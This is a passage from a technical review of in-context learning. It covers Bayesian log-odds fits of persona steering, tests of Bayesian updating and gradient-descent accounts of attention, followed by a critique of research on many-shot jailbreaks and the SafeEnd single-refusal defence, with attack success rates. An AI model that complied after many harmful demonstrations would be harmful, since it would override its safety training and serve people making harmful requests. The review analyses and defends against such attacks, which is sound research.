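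### Tests on personas and flipped labels

The main tests of the formula used five personas, each with a dataset of 1,000 yes-or-no questions asking whether a given statement is something the model would say. Three of the personas are psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic, and the other two hold that morality or life has no meaning. The answer that fits the persona is yes for half the questions and no for the other half, so a model cannot match a persona by learning to answer yes every time.

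Each prompt contained 0 to 128 questions answered in character, followed by a new question. To steer the model, the researchers took the average difference in its activations between two contrasting sets of prompts and added varying amounts of that difference at a single layer. For each combination of steering strength and number of demonstrations, they averaged the probability of the in-character answer over 100 random sequences of demonstrations. They fitted a, b, γ and α to the results at some steering strengths and used them to predict the results at the rest.

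| Test | Correlation on held-out data | Correlation for N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, personas | 0.98 | – |
| Personas with high priors, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | – |
| Sentiment with flipped labels | 0.96 | – |

The 70-billion-parameter model followed the same kind of curve but needed only a few demonstrations to take on a persona. Under the formula, this could be due to a higher prior, stronger evidence from each demonstration, or both.

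These correlations are high, but the test is easier than it sounds. The held-out data differed from the fitted data only in steering strength, so the test did not cover new personas or prompts longer than those used for fitting. All the curves also rise from low to high, so any reasonable S-shaped function would correlate well with them. Predicting the crossing points is harder, so the 0.97 there is more impressive.

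The researchers chose personas with behaviours that the models rarely showed unprompted but that were expected to reach nearly 100% within 128 demonstrations. Because of this selection, the experiments show how demonstrations can make a rare behaviour common, but they are not evidence about priors for every rare behaviour, since some may never become common this way.

The set-up has other limits. The formula allows only two concepts, while a model facing a harmful request might refuse, answer, or give a safe partial reply. Most of the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and even the largest is small compared with current commercial systems. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than single prompts, so N* poorly predicts when a particular prompt will change a model's behavior. Saying yes to an unpleasant statement also differs from answering a harmful request, so the link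 to override is indirect.

Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. In the others, it usually worked at only one layer or a few, and strong steering pushed the answers back towards an even split between yes and no, even after many demonstrations. The comparison of steering to a prior also depends on steering the model continuously. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models records of coin flips and added a steering vector once, at the end of the record, instead of throughout. After sixteen more flips, at most 12% of the vector's effect remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with over 40% of the effect of real flips. A neutral passage of the same length did not remove the vector's effect. In a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, the vector's effect lasted about as well as that of real flips.

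The flipped-label result is the most revealing about whether models recognise tasks or learn them. The model saw sentences from financial news with the three sentiment labels permuted, and had to adopt the new assignment. It needed many more demonstrations than it did for the personas, but the same formula fitted, with "labels flipped" as the target concept. Under Pan and colleagues' definition this is task learning, because the answer depends on which sentence went with which label. The formula fits both a persona the model presumably knew already and a mapping that contradicts its usual one, so a good fit alone does not show that a model is recognising a task.

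It also does not identify the mechanism. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of the formula to a task in which Llama-3.1-8B reads a random walk over a hidden network of words and predicts the next word. The words form either a ring or a grid, and the prompts mix stretches of both. The model could make its prediction by inferring the network or by copying whatever followed the current word earlier in the prompt.

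In their fits, the grid started with a lower prior than the ring, as expected if the model penalises the more complicated structure. The grid's crossing point also moved later as the share of ring text grew. They take this shift as evidence against copying, but the evidence is weak because more ring text leaves less grid text to copy from.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues' intervention on the model's activations is more convincing. They took the final hidden state from a prompt about one network and inserted it into a prompt about the other. In the later layers, this made the model favour correct neighbours even for pairs of words that had never been adjacent in the second prompt, which copying from that prompt cannot explain. The effect appeared more slowly for those pairs than for pairs that had been adjacent, so they conclude that copying and inference operate together.

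### Whether models really update by Bayes' rule

A more basic objection is that language models break rules that any Bayesian learner must obey. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested one of these rules, the martingale property, under which a learner's own guesses about future data should not, on average, change its predictions.

If a learner's average prediction drifts as it invents data from its own predictions, no choice of prior can make its behaviour Bayesian. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with every bias of a coin equally likely and sees seven heads in ten flips. It gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 0.667. It then invents an eleventh flip by drawing from that prediction. If the invented flip is heads, the prediction rises to 9/13, or 0.692. If it is tails, the prediction falls to 8/13, or 0.615. Heads comes up two-thirds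 of the time, so the average prediction is still 0.667. The average stays the same because the invented flip adds no information about the coin.

Falck and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. The models saw 50 real coin flips and then continued the sequence. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 generated flips, they fell outside that range more often. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. In a separate check, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian learner's would as real flips accumulated. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

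This objection is hard to rebut as a claim about exact Bayesian inference. Changing the order of the demonstrations can also change a model's predictions, which wouldn't happen under exact inference when the order carries no information. The replies argue instead that the violations are small, temporary or irrelevant.

Falck and colleagues note that a small chance of going astray at each step adds up. At 1% per step, a model has a 22% chance of going astray within 25 steps and 63% within 100. They therefore relied mainly on short continuations. For the same reason, the failures with long sequences of coin flips are less damaging than the failures with numbers and sentences.

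Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions, which Llama-3.1-8B answered repeatedly within a single prompt. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Supplying five answers that the model had given separately removed most of the early drift. This is almost the reverse of the coin-flip pattern, in which problems appeared late, perhaps because those prompts already held 50 observations when the test began. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient, since a model that had started copying its own earlier answers could also produce one.

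Another reply is that breaking the rule makes predictions only slightly worse. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured how much worse a model's predictions are than those of an exact Bayesian predictor, in bits per observation. After 256 coin flips the excess was 0.020 bits for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and 0.011 for one with 14 billion. But predicting from the share of heads so far would do about as well by then, so these figures are weak evidence that the models are Bayesian. The comparison is more informative after only a few observations, when the models were clearly closer to the Bayesian predictor than to raw frequencies. Even that is a weak test, because raw frequencies give zero probability to anything not yet seen.

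Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, attribute models' errors more to their priors than to their updating. All the models they tried began with a bias towards heads, and those without instruction tuning kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Including actual flips in the prompt shifted the predictions much further. The researchers then tracked predictions through 100 flips in which the coin changed from 75% heads to 25% halfway. Ordinary Bayesian updating roughly matched the shape of the predictions, but a version in which each new flip slightly reduced the weight of all the earlier ones fit much better, in some cases almost perfectly.

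Other results suggest that the size of the updates is also wrong. In *BayesBench* (2026), predictions usually moved in the right direction as coin flips accumulated, but smaller models stayed too close to even odds, while larger ones often became far too confident. Li and colleagues found that the size of the updates depends on how the prompt presents the evidence. They measured how many new flips an existing estimate was worth. For a Bayesian learner, an estimate based on 64 flips is worth 64 new ones. Across nine models, it was worth between 20 and 53 when the prompt listed the flips one by one, and between 9 and 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest model, with 397 billion weights, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned first, and so wrote out the counts, the figure was between 58 and 67 with either kind of prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that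 models re-estimate the amount of evidence from the text each time instead of keeping a running count.

The log-odds formula can still hold despite most of these objections. It requires only that demonstrations push the log-odds steadily in one direction and that steering adds a constant, so the model need not perform exact Bayesian inference. The discount α already allows later demonstrations to count less, and b is a fitted starting point whether or not anything in the model deserves to be called a belief. The objections do weaken the Bayesian explanation, because the fit does not show that the model computes a prior or an evidence strength. Those names for b and γ describe how each term affects the curve.

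The coin-flip results, however, cast doubt on the conclusion that lowering the prior can only delay a behaviour. That conclusion depends on γN^(1−α) growing without limit. If each new demonstration instead reduces the weight of earlier ones by a fixed percentage, as in Gupta and colleagues' best fits, the total evidence has a ceiling. Suppose each demonstration adds 0.5 to the log-odds and reduces the contribution of earlier ones by 5%. The total then cannot exceed 10, so demonstrations could never overcome prior odds below about 1:22,000. Li and colleagues saw something like this in Llama-3.1-8B, where a record of 64 flips carried only as much weight as 17 flips, and that weight hardly grew after the first 32.

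Estimating a coin's bias differs from choosing between two behaviours. A learner also has good reason to discount old flips when the coin changes halfway, but no such reason to discount earlier demonstrations in a prompt full of consistent compliance. However, Bigelow and colleagues stopped at 128 demonstrations and chose personas because they would take hold by then. Their data therefore can't show whether the effect of adding demonstrations keeps growing slowly or levels off too early for a much rarer behaviour to take hold.

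## Demonstrations as training examples for an implicit learner

The log-odds formula describes how behaviour changes as demonstrations accumulate, but not how a network with fixed weights could learn from them. One proposal is that the forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into a prediction, imitates training. On this view, the demonstrations are training examples for a small temporary model that exists only in the activations. In 2026, one team applied this idea to refusal and argued that demonstrations of harmful compliance act as temporary fine-tuning.

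### One gradient step inside a forward pass

Take a model that predicts y as w × x, with a single weight w. Least squares chooses w to make the squared errors small, so the loss over N examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) × Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weight by

Δw = (η/N) × Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) × xᵢ

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.4. The weight increases by 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so it becomes 2 and the prediction at x = 3 is 6.

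An attention head can get the same answer without computing a weight, by multiplying the content of each earlier position by how well that position matches the new input and adding the results. Suppose the match is the product of the two x values and the content is y. For x = 3, the matches are 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6, and the scaled sum is 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6.

The two calculations differ only in when they multiply by the new x. Gradient descent first combines the examples into a weight and then multiplies, while attention multiplies each example and then adds the results. The step size of 0.4 happens to reach the exact solution in one step. With 0.1, the weight would be 0.5 and the prediction 1.5, but the two methods would still agree.

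Von Oswald and colleagues prove the general version, for inputs and outputs with many numbers and for any starting weights. Their proof makes one change to a standard transformer by removing the softmax, the function that turns the matches into positive shares adding up to one. Attention without the softmax is called linear attention. They also trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, and training produced weights equivalent to the ones they had written by hand. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains this result by showing that one gradient step is the best a single linear attention layer can do on such problems.

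Akyürek and colleagues kept the standard transformer layers, including softmax, and their construction needs several layers to carry out one gradient step on one example. The models they trained did not always implement gradient descent. On noise-free problems with eight inputs, a 16-layer model's predictions were much closer to those of exact least squares than to those of one gradient step, or of one pass through the examples with a step for each. So even in regression, "gradient descent" does not fully describe what a larger trained transformer does.

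### How many tasks before a model learns new ones

Each training sequence in those experiments contained a new regression problem. A model trained on a limited set of problems might instead memorise them. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) looked for the point at which models stop memorising and start learning.

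Each of their tasks is a list of eight weights that turns eight inputs into one noisy output. They trained transformers on anywhere from a few tasks to about a million, with up to 16 demonstrations in a prompt, and compared the results with two ideal predictors. One is the Bayesian average described earlier, which treats the training tasks as the only possibilities and is the best possible predictor on them. The other is ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), which is the best predictor when the task could be any list of weights drawn from a bell curve.

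With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, training on more sequences from the same tasks made the model more like the memorising predictor. Above it, training on more sequences from the same tasks made the model more like ridge regression and better at solving tasks it had never seen, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

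The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, as it went from 8 to 16 to 32. This growth is slow compared with that of the space of possible tasks, which expands exponentially. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. A model with more capacity to memorise may need a greater variety of tasks before it stops memorising.

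These results match what Gibson and colleagues later found for sequences of symbols, but they do not establish which procedure the transformer uses to learn, because gradient descent is only one way to approach the ridge solution. Ridge regression is itself a Bayesian predictor with a broad prior, so the transformer is "non-Bayesian", as the title puts it, only in departing from the prior that its own training tasks would justify. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks and count them, so nobody can say which side of such a threshold a large language model falls on.

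### Whether pretrained language models do this

Transformer weights that can perform gradient descent exist, but this does not mean that training on ordinary text produces them. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, criticize earlier work for blurring the two claims and test the second on LLaMA-7B.

Some of their objections concern the hand-written weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, while the real matrices are much less sparse. The construction also builds the number of demonstrations into the weights, as the N in η/N, but a real model has to work with any number. These points count against this particular construction, though other weights might perform the same computation.

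Shen and colleagues' behavioural evidence is harder to dismiss. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever order the examples come in, but LLaMA's predictions changed when they put the same eight demonstrations in ten different orders. The predictions changed more than those of models fine-tuned with methods that do depend on order. They also fine-tuned LLaMA on the demonstrations and compared its ten most likely next tokens with those it gave when the demonstrations were in its prompt. These two lists overlapped less than the lists from two orderings of one prompt.

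Fine-tuning on a few examples also worked much worse than putting them in the prompt. After fine-tuning on eight examples, LLaMA classified 42% of news articles and 49% of film reviews correctly. It took 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%, comparable to the results with a handful of demonstrations in the prompt. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may be recognising the task.

The comparison is not quite fair to the original theory, which concerns one step on a small model inside the transformer. Shen and colleagues ran 200 passes over at most eight examples, which is likely to cause overfitting, and they mostly updated the whole network. They also tried updating single matrices where the small model might plausibly be, and found a gap there too, but they could not search every part of the network.

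*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) shows that most of the similarity another group had reported between demonstrations and fine-tuning in models trained on text had little to do with learning. The method compares how adding demonstrations changes the output of each attention layer with how fine-tuning on them changes it. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two changes point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. Trained models scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five datasets. Untrained models, which cannot learn in context, scored between 0.04 and 0.18, and at least as high as trained ones on four of the five. On a second measure, based on where the model attends, trained models scored higher on three datasets.

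Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural mismatch. In fine-tuning, the update to an early layer depends on the layers after it, because the error travels backwards through the network, but in a forward pass an early layer has no access to later ones. When they changed gradient descent so that each layer learned only from its own output, the average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

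A later line of work avoids hand-written weights altogether. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, look at one transformer block, in which an attention layer feeds a second network whose first step is to multiply by a matrix W. Without demonstrations the attention layer outputs a. With them it outputs a + δ. The block then computes W(a + δ), and it would have computed exactly the same from a alone if W had changed by

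ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

For example, suppose W = 3, a = 2 and δ = 1. The demonstrations raise the output from 3×2 = 6 to 3×(2+1) = 9. The formula gives ΔW = 3×2/4 = 1.5, and the new weight of 4.5 applied to 2 also gives 9. In this sense, a prompt is always equivalent to a change of weights in any transformer, including one with softmax. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the prompt, to later blocks and to layer normalisation (a rescaling step that real transformers use).

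The result is so general that it reveals little about learning. It holds for any prompt, including one with no task in it, and for untrained networks. Dherin and colleagues write the changes that successive tokens make as gradient descent on a loss, but point out that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way with a suitably chosen loss. They recover ordinary least squares only for linear attention with chosen weights. In a transformer trained on regression, the implied changes pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning, which is better evidence, though only for regression. The implied change also depends on the new input, whereas fine-tuning makes the same change for every input.

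### Harmful demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to refusal in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. A many-shot jailbreak is a prompt that puts many demonstrations of compliance with harmful requests before a new harmful request. Chen and colleagues tried to explain why these jailbreaks tend to become more effective as the number of demonstrations grows.

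Chen and colleagues first tracked the hidden state at the last token of a fixed harmful request, placed after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They plotted these states along the two directions in which the hidden states of separate harmful and harmless prompts varied most. With one demonstration, the states lay among the harmful prompts, where the models refuse. The states moved toward the harmless prompts with each increase in demonstrations, and were on the harmless side at 16. Chen and colleagues describe this drift as steady and nearly linear.

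The ordering is clear, but its cause is less clear. The map comes from isolated prompts, so simply placing a request after other text could cause some of the movement. Testing an equally long run of harmless demonstrations would show how much.

Their explanation has three parts. They write down the weights that a model would have after real fine-tuning on the harmful examples. From Dherin and colleagues they take the equivalence between a prompt and a change of weights. Then they give an equation for the hidden state Z of the request x:

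Z*(x; θ) = Z(x; θ − (η/N) × Σ ∇L(example i))

Here θ stands for the weights and ∇L for the gradient of the loss on one harmful example. For a small step, the hidden state moves by approximately −(η/N) times the summed effects of the separate gradients. Chen and colleagues say this "elegantly proves" that processing N examples moves the hidden state in the direction that fine-tuning on them would.

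### What the derivation assumes

The left-hand side of the equation is supposed to be the hidden state after the model reads the demonstrations, and the right-hand side is the hidden state after a gradient step. Their equality needs proof, but the rest of the derivation only approximates the right-hand side.

The equation comes from *COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026), a method for steering a model with a few examples. Sharma and Trivedi use real gradients to calculate how a gradient step on the examples would change the hidden states, then add that change while the model runs. They don't claim that the equation describes what a model does when it reads examples, and they list prompting as a separate method.

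Dherin and colleagues' equivalence cannot fill the gap because it holds for every prompt, whether full of refusals or recipes, and so does not by itself show which way the weights appear to move. Chen and colleagues need the implied weight change to match the gradient for harmful answers in particular. Their experiments measure the drift and the rate of harmful replies, but not this match. They could test it by taking a real gradient step on the demonstrations, measuring how the hidden state moves, and comparing that movement with the drift. The untrained models in Deutch and colleagues' study show why such a test would need a baseline.

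A second problem is that the equation divides by N. If harmful demonstrations have similar gradients, their average is about the same for 16 as for one, so the equation predicts no growth. In the regression, listing each of the two examples twice leaves the average gradient unchanged, so the weight is still 2 and the prediction still 6. Adding the gradients without averaging would double the weight to 4. Chen and colleagues use a sum when they describe real fine-tuning, but switch to an average for the hidden state. A larger sample makes an average less noisy, so more demonstrations might make the drift more consistent, but this wouldn't by itself make it longer.

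One could repair the equation by letting the step size grow with N, but then the growth would be an assumption. Attention might also repair it, because softmax weights sum to a fixed total and a longer run of demonstrations might take a larger share of that total from the rest of the prompt. The derivation does not include this effect, which would level off as the share approached one.

Even a derivation without these gaps would have a rival, because accumulating evidence also predicts drift. If the log-odds of complying lie along a direction in the hidden states, as Bigelow and colleagues assume, each compliance demonstration should move the hidden state further along it. The accounts differ in how far it should move. The table gives the predicted distance, taking the effect of one demonstration as 1:

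| Demonstrations | Equal gradient steps, added | Equal gradient steps, averaged | Evidence formula with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

The observed ordering rules out only the averaged version, which is the one in Chen and colleagues' equation. Comparing the direction of the drift with a real gradient would be more informative than measuring the distances, because α is fitted and the evidence formula also gives a straight line when α is 0.

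### One refusal against many demonstrations

The practical result is more impressive than the theory. Chen and colleagues add a single fixed demonstration to the end of the prompt, after the harmful request. It consists of a general harmful request and a short refusal, and it is the same for every model and attack. They call the method SafeEnd. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew a harmful reply after many harmful demonstrations, as judged by the classifier LlamaGuard-3, on two standard sets of harmful requests:

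| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, SafeEnd | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5 | 4.2 | 74.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5 | 3.5 | 43.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |

Two defences that fine-tune the model brought Llama's HarmBench rate down only to 28.0% and 25.0%. With SafeEnd, Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1 to 77.8, and it refused 9.2% of harmless requests that look dangerous, up from 9.0%. One of the fine-tuning defences raised that refusal rate to 28.0%.

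The paper is inconsistent about how many demonstrations produced the undefended rates. The main results give 32, but in a later test of longer prompts, Llama reached 63.5% at 64 demonstrations and went no higher with up to 256. Qwen rose from 22.0% to 39.5% between 32 and 256 demonstrations. With SafeEnd, both models stayed at about 4% or below throughout the test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an automated judge makes errors and call for tests against attackers who adapt to the defence.

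This result does not fit a model in which every example contributes an equal gradient step. If a refusal pushed as hard as a harmful demonstration, but in the opposite direction, 32 demonstrations and one refusal would leave a net push of 31 steps. If the steps were averaged, 31/33, or about 94%, of the drift would remain.

The refusal only has to cancel enough of the drift to make the model refuse again, but that is still a large part of it. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found that the same Llama model gave harmful replies to 1.5% of requests without demonstrations, though on a different set of requests. Going from 1.5% to 63.5% raises the log-odds by about 4.7, and going from 63.5% to 4.2% lowers them by about 3.7. On this rough estimate, one refusal undid more than three-quarters of the effect of 32 or more demonstrations, so it had at least as much effect as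 25 average ones. The simple evidence formula has the same problem, because it gives later demonstrations less weight.

Chen and colleagues answer that the gradients are unequal. They argue that safety training teaches a model to map a wide range of harmful requests to one compact region of refusals, so a refusal produces a large, concentrated gradient, while harmful demonstrations produce weak, scattered ones. They do not measure the size of either kind of gradient.

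The argument rests on Zhang and colleagues, who repaired damaged models by fine-tuning them on a single refusal. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful replies to 95.5% of requests. After fine-tuning on the one refusal, it gave none. They found that the gradient for a refusal lies mostly in a few directions, with 20 accounting for 92% of its squared size in this model, and that its main directions are nearly opposite to those of harmful examples. This supports the claim that the push from a refusal is concentrated. It doesn't show that one refusal gives a large push in one step, because the repair took ten passes over the example, each changing the weights.

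The gradient's size may even predict the opposite effect. With the usual loss, an example has a large gradient when the model finds it improbable. Refusals were improbable in Zhang and colleagues' damaged models, so their gradients were large. Chen and colleagues' equation takes gradients at the weights of an undamaged model, where refusing is likely and complying is not. Other things being equal, the harmful demonstrations should therefore have the larger gradients. One could instead take the refusal's gradient after the drift, when refusing has become unlikely, but then the small-step approximation around the original weights no longer applies.

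The position of a refusal in the prompt matters more than the gradient account suggests. On HarmBench, the same refusal left Llama's rate at 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. A rival defence that inserts ten safety examples into the prompt left it at 55.0%. If demonstrations acted as an average of gradients, their order would not matter, and ten refusals should do more than one.

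Forgetting alone cannot explain the effect of position either. If each demonstration shrank the contribution of all earlier ones by a fixed fraction, that fraction would have to be at least half for one final refusal to cancel any number of equally strong demonstrations. Five demonstrations would then have at least 97% of the effect of an unlimited number, but Qwen's rate kept climbing between 32 and 256 demonstrations.

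The placement also conflicts with Chen and colleagues' account of the defence, in which the refusal moves the harmful request's hidden state back to safety. In these models, each position draws only on earlier ones, so text added after the request cannot change the request's hidden state. It can only affect later positions, including those where the model writes its reply.

A simpler explanation is that the refusal triggers a behaviour the model still has, just before it answers. That would be task recognition, which could need only a single example. It would also explain why SafeEnd cut harmful replies to 0.0% against two attacks that use gradual or adaptive conversation, one of which had succeeded every time on GPT-4o with AdvBench requests. Those attacks need not contain a long run of harmful demonstrations whose gradients a refusal could cancel.

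Part of the effect might also arise because the harmful request is no longer the last one in the prompt. The nearly unchanged mathematics scores suggest that models still find and answer the earlier question when it is harmless. Testing a harmless exchange in the same position would show how much of the protection depends on the refusal itself.

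## Attention heads that recognise the task and heads that learn the mapping

Researchers often cannot tell from a model's behaviour alone whether a prompt triggered a task the model already knew or taught it a new one, so they have looked inside models for parts that only recognise known tasks or only learn new ones. They have focused on attention heads because only heads can move information from the demonstrations to the position where the model writes its answer.

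### Heads that copy

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which marks every position with the token before it. The induction head finds the position marked "Mrs" and copies the token there, "Dalloway".

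*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. Early on, those with more than one layer went through a short phase in which they formed induction heads and became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models undid much of this gain. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. The researchers argued that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, but called their evidence for this preliminary and indirect.

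Attention heads that copy labels from the prompt can support either task recognition or task learning. A head that attends to every label in the prompt makes all the labels more likely, which helps the model recognise the task. A head that attends only to labels that followed similar inputs uses the pairing between inputs and labels, so it contributes to task learning.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found heads that use the pairing of inputs with labels. They gave models demonstrations with consistently wrong labels, such as "negative" for every positive film review. With 40 such demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than with correct ones. They also read off the answer that the model favoured after each layer. Correct and wrong demonstrations gave similar accuracy until about the middle of the network, after which accuracy rose with correct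 demonstrations and fell with wrong ones. Removing everything after layer 16 of 28 raised accuracy with wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered accuracy with correct labels only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

To find the heads that copy wrong labels from the demonstrations, which they call false induction heads, Halawi and colleagues scored each head by its attention to labels that followed inputs of the same class as the new input, minus its average attention to other labels. Removing the five highest-scoring heads from GPT-J narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations by 38.9% on average over 14 datasets, while removing five random heads barely changed it. They had picked the heads using only a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals, so the heads evidently copy labels in many tasks.

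A head that copies wrong labels may be useful in other tasks. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition problems whose answers are all off by one, and traced the rule to heads that work much like induction heads. It warns that removing such heads to make a model more truthful could have unintended side effects, because they also help with a cipher and with addition in base 8.

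### Vectors that carry a task

If heads gather information about the task, that information should be present in the hidden state just before the model answers. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this by moving a hidden state between prompts. They gave a model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and saved the hidden state at the last arrow, partway through the network. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the hidden state at the arrow with the saved one. Models often gave the right colour, even though the saved state could not contain information about corn.

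A task vector is an internal activation, taken from a prompt with demonstrations, that produces the task's behaviour in a prompt without them. Across 18 tasks and seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, task vectors preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that models had with demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor a task vector, models reached only 10–20% of their accuracy with demonstrations. Task vectors could also override demonstrations. When the prompt showed how to pick the last item of a list and the researchers inserted the vector for picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

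Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced similar vectors to particular heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output at a time with its average, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. In GPT-J, they added up the average outputs of the ten most effective of 448 heads and called the sum a function vector. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer with ten demonstrations.

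| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled answers | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These results fit task recognition well, since pretraining covers most of the tasks, such as translating words and naming capitals. Todd and colleagues say that a function vector triggers a procedure rather than carrying it out. Adding the vector in a late layer had much less effect, as one would expect if too few layers remained to run the procedure.

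How the vector forms is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with one-token answers and caution that more complex tasks may need something more elaborate than a single vector.

### Which heads matter most

Induction heads and the heads behind function vectors are both candidates for the main mechanism of few-shot prompting. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each.

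Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both measures, but function-vector heads still tended to have high induction scores. This overlap matters because disabling induction heads at first seemed to lower accuracy considerably. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion weights lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still lowered accuracy sharply with the top induction heads spared.

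The conflict with Olsson and colleagues arises largely because the two teams measured different things. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. On that measure, induction heads also mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the 12 models. Yin and Steinhardt's test favours function-vector heads to some extent, because they chose those heads for their effect on correct few-shot answers but chose induction heads for their attention to repeated random tokens. They reduced this bias by using separate tasks to choose the heads and to test them.

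The two types may also be related. In the Pythia models, strong induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads become induction heads.

Disabling a whole group of attention heads can hide what the individual heads do. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small Pythia models pairs of numbers labelled A or B by a hidden rule, for example A if the numbers add up to more than 7. Some of the heads that responded to the labels supported the correct answer, and others suppressed it. In one model, removing either set shifted the balance between the two answers by a similar amount but in opposite directions, and removing both had almost no net effect. That model was right only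 54.6% of the time before any heads were removed, so the finding may not carry over to models that are good at the task. Still, a null result from removing a group of heads is weak evidence that the heads do nothing.

### A score for recognition and a score for learning

Function vectors show that attention heads matter, but not whether they recognise the task or learn the mapping. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, by Yang, Cho and Inoue, scores each head separately for task recognition and task learning.

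The scores use the fact that a transformer adds the output of every head to the hidden state. At the end, it scores each token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final hidden state with an output vector belonging to that token. Let a be what a head adds at the last position of the prompt, and let u_y be the output vector of label y. Together the label vectors define a flat region called the task subspace, which is a plane if there are two labels. Let P stand for projection onto that region, and let y* be the correct label. The scores are

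recognition score = ‖Pa‖

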